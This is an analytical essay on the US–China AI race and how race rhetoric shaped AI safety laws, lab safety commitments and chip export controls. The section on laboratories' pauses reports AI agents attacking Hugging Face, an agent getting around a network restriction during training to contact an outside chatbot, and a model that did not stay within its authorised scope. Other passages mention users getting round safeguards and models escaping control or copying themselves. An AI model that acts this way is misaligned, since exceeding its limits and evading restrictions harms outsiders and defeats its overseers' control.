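*Whoever Wins AI* (2026), an opinion article in Random Lengths News, argues more cynically that Trump uses hostility to China as a tool and drops it when it threatens the AI boom, which by some estimates accounts for about half of the S&P 500's growth in 2026. His support for Huang's return to Nvidia fits this account, but the remote-access rule does not fit well, because the administration issued it just after the scandal wiped nearly $1 trillion off the value of large technology companies in a day.

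The critics have interests too. Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, also funds the Tarbell Center, where Lu is a resident journalist. It also supported CSET and RAND, two of the institutions Lu credits with shaping Biden's containment policy. It has therefore funded both people who promoted the race with China and people who criticise it. That makes it hard to dismiss either group as speaking for a single funder, but it also means a small number of donors pay for much of the debate.

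The evidence suggests that companies did not create the rivalry, but that they extended the race framing to issues less connected to China, such as copyright, and influenced some individual decisions. The government had begun to restrict Chinese access to chips before companies organised around AGI. Companies probably had the most influence where officials were already inclined to agree with them.

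### Public opinion

Voters seem less willing than the White House to trade safety for speed. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded to continue the NSCAI's work, so the result is unlikely to reflect a sponsor's opposition to competing with China. But the question was about rules and speed in general, and more respondents might have chosen speed if it had said that China would otherwise take the lead.

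By the autumn of 2026 AI had become an election issue for more local reasons. The Associated Press describes complaints from voters of both parties about data centres that take farmland and water and raise electricity bills. Trump continued to support the data centres while politicians in both parties distanced themselves. A voter can want the United States to stay ahead of China and still object to a data centre nearby, so this opposition is weak evidence of how many Americans reject the race itself.

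## Effects on safety rules and safety spending

Talk of a race with China could weaken AI safety by blocking laws, limiting public funding for safety work, or leading laboratories to take fewer precautions. The effect on laws is the easiest to check because vetoes and votes are public. The effects on funding and laboratories are harder to isolate, because governments might have spent little on safety anyway and laboratories compete with each other as well as with China.

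### SB 1047 and the attempts to override state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI opposed the bill in a public letter, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government because they affected national security and American competitiveness. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and could give the public a false sense of security. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he was probably thinking about the state's industry at least as much as China.

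Since 2025 the main dispute has been over pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into that year's budget bill. Abiri recounts that the ban's supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a second attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed.

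Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and he barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

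Federal pressure can still make a state law harder to pass or to keep. In a February 2026 letter, the White House told the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by another Republican, Doug Fiefia, that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee had approved the bill unanimously, but the Senate did not pass it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes the letter's objection that the bill could not be fixed, an objection unrelated to China. In Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department sued over a 2024 law on AI used in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with one that EPIC says lacks many of the original's safety and testing requirements.

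These two cases are better evidence of lost safety rules than the failed bills in Congress. The administration cites the race with China in its general case against state regulation, but it is hard to tell how much the race mattered in either state.

Companies would have a reason to want pre-emption even if China had no AI industry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its economist estimates that pre-emption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The complaint about inconsistent rules is more convincing. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take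 Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the group's president as saying that some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they need to do it.

Politicians often combine the two arguments. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, presented her March 2026 draft as "one federal rulebook" that would help the United States win the global AI race, according to Biometric Update. But the draft would impose a duty of care on AI developers and require safeguards for children, so politicians who support pre-emption and talk about winning do not necessarily want fewer rules.

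### Would fewer rules help?

Abiri uses the term "mutually assured deregulation" for what happens when each country drops its rules to beat the other. Even if the race is real, he expects deregulation to make the United States less secure, first through hacking and disinformation, then through easier access to biological weapons, and eventually through AI that nobody can control. He argues that American leads don't last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also thinks clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about their liability.

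The point about short leads is a strong argument against accepting a permanent loss of oversight for a few months' advantage. The claim that rules impose little burden is less certain. As Abiri acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules. One review he cites found that these generally had small effects on competitiveness, but a month's delay may matter more to a frontier laboratory than to a factory. The burden also depends on the rule. Publishing a safety plan takes a few employees' time, whereas a ban on training above a certain size would stop the work altogether.

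### The laws that passed

California, New York and Illinois regulated frontier developers despite the pressure from the federal government. The table compares their laws with the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in July 2026.

| Law or bill | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers publish plans for catastrophic risks; incident reports; protection for whistleblowers |
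| New York, RAISE Act | Safety disclosures and incident reports; a new state oversight office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly independent audits of developers' safeguards, starting in 2028 |
| Federal, FRONTIER Act (not passed) | Published plans, yearly audits and incident reports; continuous outside assessment of the largest developers; emergency federal orders |

SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure and is milder than SB 1047. The opposition in 2024 may therefore have affected the content of California's law, though it did not stop the state from passing one.

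The laboratories helped shape the later laws. Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in the negotiations in Illinois, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). In July 2026 OpenAI's Chris Lehane praised "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws create a national standard before Congress acts. Sixteen months earlier, the company had asked Washington for relief from state laws, arguing that those laws could help China. China was not much further behind by July 2026, but OpenAI now had state laws it could accept, which suggests its earlier argument about China was at least partly a bargaining position.

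### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill began in June 2026 as part of a 269-page draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In return, the largest developers would have faced audits every six months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that pre-emption of state law could take effect before the federal replacement was ready, because the tests and certified assessors that the draft relied on did not exist yet. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also objected. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan then limited pre-emption to the catastrophic risks that the federal rules would cover. Trahan's office said this won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft.

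According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the July version of the bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and adds duties as a company's revenue and AI spending grow. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by helping someone make a weapon, by acting without human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime, or by escaping its developer's control.

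The bill's strongest provision would let the commerce secretary order a company to stop developing, releasing or even internally using a model in cases of imminent danger. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only if the secretary found that the danger persisted. Companies could challenge an order in court, and breaking one could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. American companies could therefore have to pause while their Chinese rivals carried on. The summary does not make an order depend on how far ahead the United States is.

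Supporters nevertheless cite the rivalry with China to justify the bill, so concern about China does not always lead politicians to oppose safety rules. Obernolte said in a statement that the bill would ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that innovation and guardrails were both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries", according to Lori Trahan's office. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, gives tracking national security risks as a reason for his own AI bill. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on it in September (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

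After the Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, Trahan outlined a stricter version. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, let officials order companies to correct inadequate safeguards, and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. By the end of November she had not released the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Democrats' 56 seats in the new Senate are short of the 60 usually needed to bring a bill to a vote, and Trump can veto any bill that passes.

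Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump sees the industry as critical to both global competition and the American stock market. Either reason would be enough to explain his resistance to limits. Congress is also slow to act on technology. Eleven less controversial bills from the same package cleared a House committee in the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The lack of a federal safety law by December 2026 is therefore weak evidence of the race argument's effect.

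### Voters and the China argument

In April 2026, Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for progressive campaigns, asked voters to choose between stricter AI safety rules and a lead over China, which Gallup's 2025 survey had not done. Most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to the firm's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. TIME reported on a 2024 poll commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, which favours slower AI development. In that poll, 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to enforce safety restrictions and stop any country from building very powerful AI, while 23% wanted it to build such AI as fast as possible to outpace China.

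Other surveys show that many voters do care about being ahead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that support for US leadership grows with familiarity with AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important for the United States to lead in AI. These results are consistent with the others, because a person can want both a lead and safety rules, and only a question that makes people choose between them shows which they value more.

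A proper experiment would ask one random group about safety rules and another about the same rules with a warning about China. The closest one, from 2019, showed Americans different messages about an arms race with China and measured their support for investing in military AI. Most of the messages changed little, according to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. People knew much less about AI then, and views on weapons may not carry over to safety rules such as audits. But the result doesn't support the idea that mentioning a race is enough to change voters' minds. If the argument works in Washington, it probably works on officials and members of Congress more than on the public.

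Chinese citizens do not seem keen to give up rules on AI. In a seven-country survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Answers in China may partly reflect official policy, which already favours regulation.

### Public money for safety

The US government's main office for testing frontier models began in the Commerce Department as the AI Safety Institute. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for it. The Pentagon's AI budget request that year was about 180 times as large. Britain started what became its own institute with £100 million in 2023, though that money was meant to last more than one year.

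In 2025, Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their government AI institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. CAISI's instructions also changed to include assessing AI from rival countries, as it did when it tested DeepSeek's models.

The June 2026 draft in Congress, which has not been enacted, would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That $100 million a year would be about one dollar for every $6,500 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. A testing office doesn't need to match the cost of the data centres, because examining a model takes far less computing power than training it.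 It is more useful to compare the office's budget with the number of models and risks it has to examine, both of which are growing quickly.

The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated in 2024 that only about 2% of AI research papers published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. The estimate excludes laboratories' unpublished work and does not measure spending. Most of today's race rhetoric came later, so it cannot have caused the low share.

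The race doesn't easily explain the size of the budgets either. The American institute was already small under Biden, whose officials wanted both safety rules and a lead over China. Britain, which isn't trying to beat China to AGI, also spends very little compared with the companies. A simpler explanation is that companies expect to earn back what they spend on better models, while government safety testing depends on what a legislature thinks it can afford. The race may have had more influence on what the testing offices look for. An office that has to justify its budget on national security grounds has more reason to study hacking, weapons and Chinese models than harm to ordinary users.

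### Laboratories' promises and pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its next models. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this kind of behaviour.

Anthropic's policy change is good evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, but it is little evidence about the contest between the US and China, because the competitor doesn't have to be Chinese and Anthropic's closest rivals are American. Outsiders would also find it hard to check a promise that depends on a lead, since the company itself decides how large its lead is and how large a lead is enough.

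OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Reuters reported that it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

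These pauses are evidence against the view that a company in a race can never stop without losing too much ground. None of the companies waited for China to agree, and OpenAI gave up a product release. But the August pause lasted only two weeks, about 7% of the seven-month average lead that Epoch has measured, and OpenAI kept working on other things during it. The companies were also reacting to failures that had already happened, some of which had harmed outsiders, so the pauses do not show that they would stop because of a warning alone.

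China came up more once the discussion moved from pauses at single companies to slowing the whole industry. Amodei's September plan depended on keeping China behind, and Trump responded to it by talking about winning. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, noting that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. His objection would apply even without competition from China, because a company that trusts its own judgement sees no need for a common limit.

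On 29 September Altman, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Elon Musk and Google's Sundar Pichai signed an accord with Trump on internal and external safety audits. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and does not rule out later regulation. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing", and a voluntary accord fits his view that rules could make America lose its lead. But each company still faces the problem behind Anthropic's policy change, which is that no one can force its rivals to take the same precautions.

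### Security as a reason for caution

Fear of China has also produced safety measures. Trump at first regulated AI lightly to help beat China, but by May 2026 he was reportedly considering government oversight of new models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In June he set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Anthropic's April disclosure about its bug-finding model probably did more to change minds in the White House than arguments about superintelligence.

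Protecting models against theft also serves both aims. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to guard their models' weights and would treat unauthorised access to them as a safety incident. Security that keeps Chinese spies away from a company's weights also keeps out criminals, and it helps the company notice a model trying to copy itself to another computer. But security can also make models less safe when it leads to secrecy, because outside researchers can't check a model they are not allowed to see.

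Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute think the national security framing makes AI more dangerous. Their 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, starts from the risk threshold, the level of danger above which someone has to act. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop this approach during the Cold War. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought engineers should estimate the risk, and a democratic society should then decide how much of it to accept.

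Nobody has set such a threshold for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers and AI safety organisations have filled the gap themselves, using the supposed race with China to justify putting unreliable systems into weapons and public infrastructure. Adversaries could exploit the systems' flaws, so lowering standards to stay ahead of China could make the United States easier to attack.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's tolerance of "imperfect alignment" is close to what the paper describes. Its case for doubting that AI works well enough to matter is less convincing now that AI agents have broken into real companies' systems. But those break-ins strengthen its argument about reliability, because an agent that attacks a target nobody chose is unfit for military use, however capable it is.

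The history Khlaaf and Myers West describe also complicates their conclusion. Starr developed his limits during a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, and he supported the use of the atomic bomb on Japan. Rivalry did not stop the United States from setting strict standards for nuclear power, so it need not prevent strict standards for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West would answer that elected representatives and regulators helped set the nuclear standards, while companies are setting those for AI.

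The FRONTIER Act would move part of that decision to the government, but it contains no number like Starr's. A developer's precautions would be acceptable if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Trahan's office does not define those benefits in its summary. If they include staying ahead of China, a company could use the race to argue that a more dangerous model is acceptable.

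## Export controls: how they work and how they changed

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) its current powers over exports. The act exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public before changing rules, so it can change them quickly. BIS has changed them many times since 2022, tightening controls on China under Biden and both tightening and loosening them under Trump.

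BIS keeps a list of controlled products, which numbers advanced AI chips 3A090 and servers containing them 4A090. Whether a listed product needs a licence depends on where it is going, who will use it and what for. BIS applies its strictest chip rules to Macau and to "Country Group D:5", the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. Since 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. BIS reminded them of this in guidance of 31 May 2026, which Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes.

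How strict a licence requirement is depends on how officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they turn down nearly every application, while under "case-by-case review" they may well approve it. BIS can therefore open or close a market without changing which goods need a licence. It can also target individual companies. It can put a foreign company on the Entity List, so that suppliers need a licence to sell it even goods they could sell freely to others. Or it can send an American company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for particular sales without a published rule.

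The rules also apply to many goods made outside the United States. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains that they cover foreign products with at least 25% American content, or 10% if the destination is under sanctions. Under the foreign direct product rule, they can also cover a product with no American parts if its makers used American technology or equipment. A chip designed in Shenzhen and manufactured in Taiwan may need an American licence because the factory uses American machines.

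Chips are easier to control than the other things an AI developer needs. Methods spread through papers and staff, and data is easy to copy, but chips have to be manufactured and shipped, and few companies can make the best ones. The US government also controls chipmaking tools, because a ban on chips would stop working once China could produce its own. The official reason for both controls is military. BIS wrote in 2023 that China wanted the chips for AI "used in military applications", according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023).

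### How Nvidia designed chips to fit the limits

BIS measures a chip's computing power as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

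The first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered chips that both had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule included data speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the H100's full computing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence.

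A year later BIS closed this gap. It dropped the speed of the connection as a criterion, as Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules, Export Controls For Advanced Computing* (2023) reports, and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Since then, a data-centre chip has been subject to control if it meets any of these conditions:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
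- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 3.2 or more

The density threshold stops chipmakers from avoiding the controls by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia had cut the H100 into four equal chips, each would have had a TPP of under 4,000, and a buyer could have wired them back together. But each chip would still have had the H100's density of about 19, so the rule would cover it. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 would need an area of more than 2,500 square millimetres, three times that of the H100, to fall outside the rule.

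Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. Its TPP is just over 1% below the limit of 2,400, and its density is too low to meet the last condition. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications, with density calculated from the size of the chip.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,800 | 15,800 | 2,368 | 15,800 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 | 19.4 |
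| Connection to other chips (GB/s) | 900 | 400 | 900 | 900 |
| Memory speed (GB/s) | 3,350 | 3,350 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Above the October 2022 limits? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Above the October 2023 limits? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's computing power but faster memory, and neither rule limited memory speed. The chip is poor for training but surprisingly good for running models that answer users, because a model has to reread its internal numbers from memory for each new piece of text it writes.

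### Denial under Biden

The 2022 and 2023 rules were clear victories for the denial strategy. BIS worried that Chinese buyers would get chips through other countries, so the 2023 package extended licence requirements to 43 countries and added 13 companies to the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Sellers of chips just below the main limits had to notify BIS in advance so that it could object.

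In December 2024, BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools, and added about 140 names to the Entity List, to stop China from building its own chip supply. It claimed authority over foreign chipmaking tools that contain any American chip and told exporters to presume that all foreign tools do. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that this covered virtually every chipmaking tool in the world, although BIS exempted companies in some allied countries from parts of the package.

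Despite its name, the last Biden rule, the "AI Diffusion Rule" of January 2025, did more to restrict AI worldwide than to spread it. It required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, China and other adversaries could not buy at all, and most other countries were each limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s over three years. The stated aim, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions. The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models for the first time.

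Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Supporters of diffusion had won, at least outside China. Limiting chip sales to India or the Gulf states makes sense if the danger is that the chips will end up in China, but it also gives those countries a reason to look for another supplier.

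### The H20 and H200 decisions

The government returned to denial in April 2025, when it told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China after all. But in July Nvidia said that officials had assured it of licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. John Moolenaar of the House select committee on China objected that the H20 had "played a significant role" in the rise of companies like DeepSeek, according to Wccftech's *House CCP Committee's Chair*.

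Paying the government a share of the price does not make a dangerous chip safer to sell. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some former officials saw such deals as trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions, which earlier governments had refused to do. It suggests that Congress examine whether the government may take the money.

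In December 2025 Trump approved the H200, this time for a 25% share. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's computing power and far exceeds the 2023 limits. According to press reports that Moolenaar cited, part of the reasoning was that Huawei had caught up enough to make the ban pointless. Moolenaar replied that Huawei's progress depended on chips it had obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next product would be worse because the company had to rely on Chinese factories. He also argued that total computing power mattered more than the efficiency of a single chip, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*.

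The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into law on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the limits at a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900. The government set these limits to fit two existing chips, whereas in 2023 Nvidia had designed a chip to fit the government's limits. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained well above the new limits.

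For chips within these limits, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to several conditions:

- Exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.
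- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

The first two conditions protect American customers and limit China's total computing power. The last condition is harder to enforce, because it relies on a company in China to keep out users whom the Chinese state may want to let in. BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad, so Alibaba had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one in Malaysia.

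Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said at a hearing that unrestricted sales of Nvidia's chips would probably let China overtake the United States in the "AI arms race", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). On 19 November he used a power under the 2018 act to publish the licence data, as the committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). These four companies,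 all on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, account for 31% of the approved chips.

These are approvals, so they are weak evidence of how many chips arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that none had reached the buyers by May, and that in July a Commerce official described shipments as very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. Advocates of diffusion won the argument in Washington in December 2025, but Chinese laboratories seem to have received little extra computing power as a result.

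### Beijing's countermeasures

Beijing did not want Nvidia's chips as much as either side in Washington had assumed. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced the H20's return, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Beijing later required approval for the H200, which also undercut the American plan to keep China dependent on Nvidia. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that Beijing wanted to push demand towards Chinese semiconductors even though the H200 was better.

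China has also responded by restricting mineral exports. It refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking machines. In summer 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS announced new controls on memory and chipmaking tools, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

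The most forceful exchange began in late September 2025, when BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on the list. On 9 October China announced licence requirements for foreign products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value. China copied the American method of controlling goods made in other countries but set a much lower threshold than the American 25%. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the American suspension as part of the trade negotiations.

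Neither hawkish position prevailed here. Washington gave up a measure meant to deny China technology because Beijing could hurt American manufacturers in return, and anyone who proposes new controls now has to consider the risk of similar retaliation. Both governments were also willing to trade their export controls, which weakens the claim that such controls are purely a matter of security.

### Controls on models, June 2026

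On 12 June 2026 the United States applied export controls to finished AI models for the first time. In an "is informed" letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

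The government was concerned about hacking. Officials had reportedly heard from an American company that researchers could get round the safeguards that kept users from the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic said it had seen evidence only of a narrow trick that revealed minor, known flaws, which other companies' models could also find. It supports a government power to block unsafe models but said this use of the power was neither transparent nor fair. Anthropic was losing sales at the time, so it had a financial stake in its assessment of the danger.

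Parts of the legal basis were weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds, a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence. The rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered all foreigners. The letter also treated online access to a model as an export, although BIS had said in opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

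On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later he withdrew the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, ending the controls after 18 days, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser say the administration also extended the controls to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But Mayer Brown describes another developer, evidently OpenAI, as releasing its new models first to a small group "at the government's request", which is not the same as a licence requirement.

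This was the most extreme form of denial, and it affected allies as much as China. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that it taught foreign customers not to rely on American AI. They point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the next day and advertised access without borders. The release was probably already planned, since a model can't be built overnight, but Washington's action gave Z.ai its advertising message.

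### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could apparently rent advanced chips that they were not allowed to buy. The 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not specify whether this included chips in a Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers, and companies assumed that it did not. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then joined the top ten importers of AI chips.

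BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. The rule applies in every country and to all companies from Group D:5 and Macau. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Data centres that work as a single pool count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the chips among several buildings.

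DeepSeek reported that it trained the model behind its January 2025 release on 2,048 H800s in a little under two months. With 760 such chips, the same training would take about five months. The threshold does not stop a Chinese laboratory from training such a model abroad, but current frontier models need far more computing power.

Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), if the operator can't or won't answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the Chinese customers. An operator that takes on such customers above the threshold after delivery needs a licence too. Operators that already served them have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get one. BIS exempted systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those that online shops and social media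 companies run on the same chips.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes an exception for companies with headquarters in the United States, provided that BIS receives monthly reports on the shipments. This makes it easier for an American cloud company to build in Malaysia than for a Malaysian one. The United Arab Emirates has a separate licence requirement, with an exception for approved companies. For chip factories, BIS tightened the checks on who designed a chip, which makes it harder for a Chinese company to order one through an intermediary.

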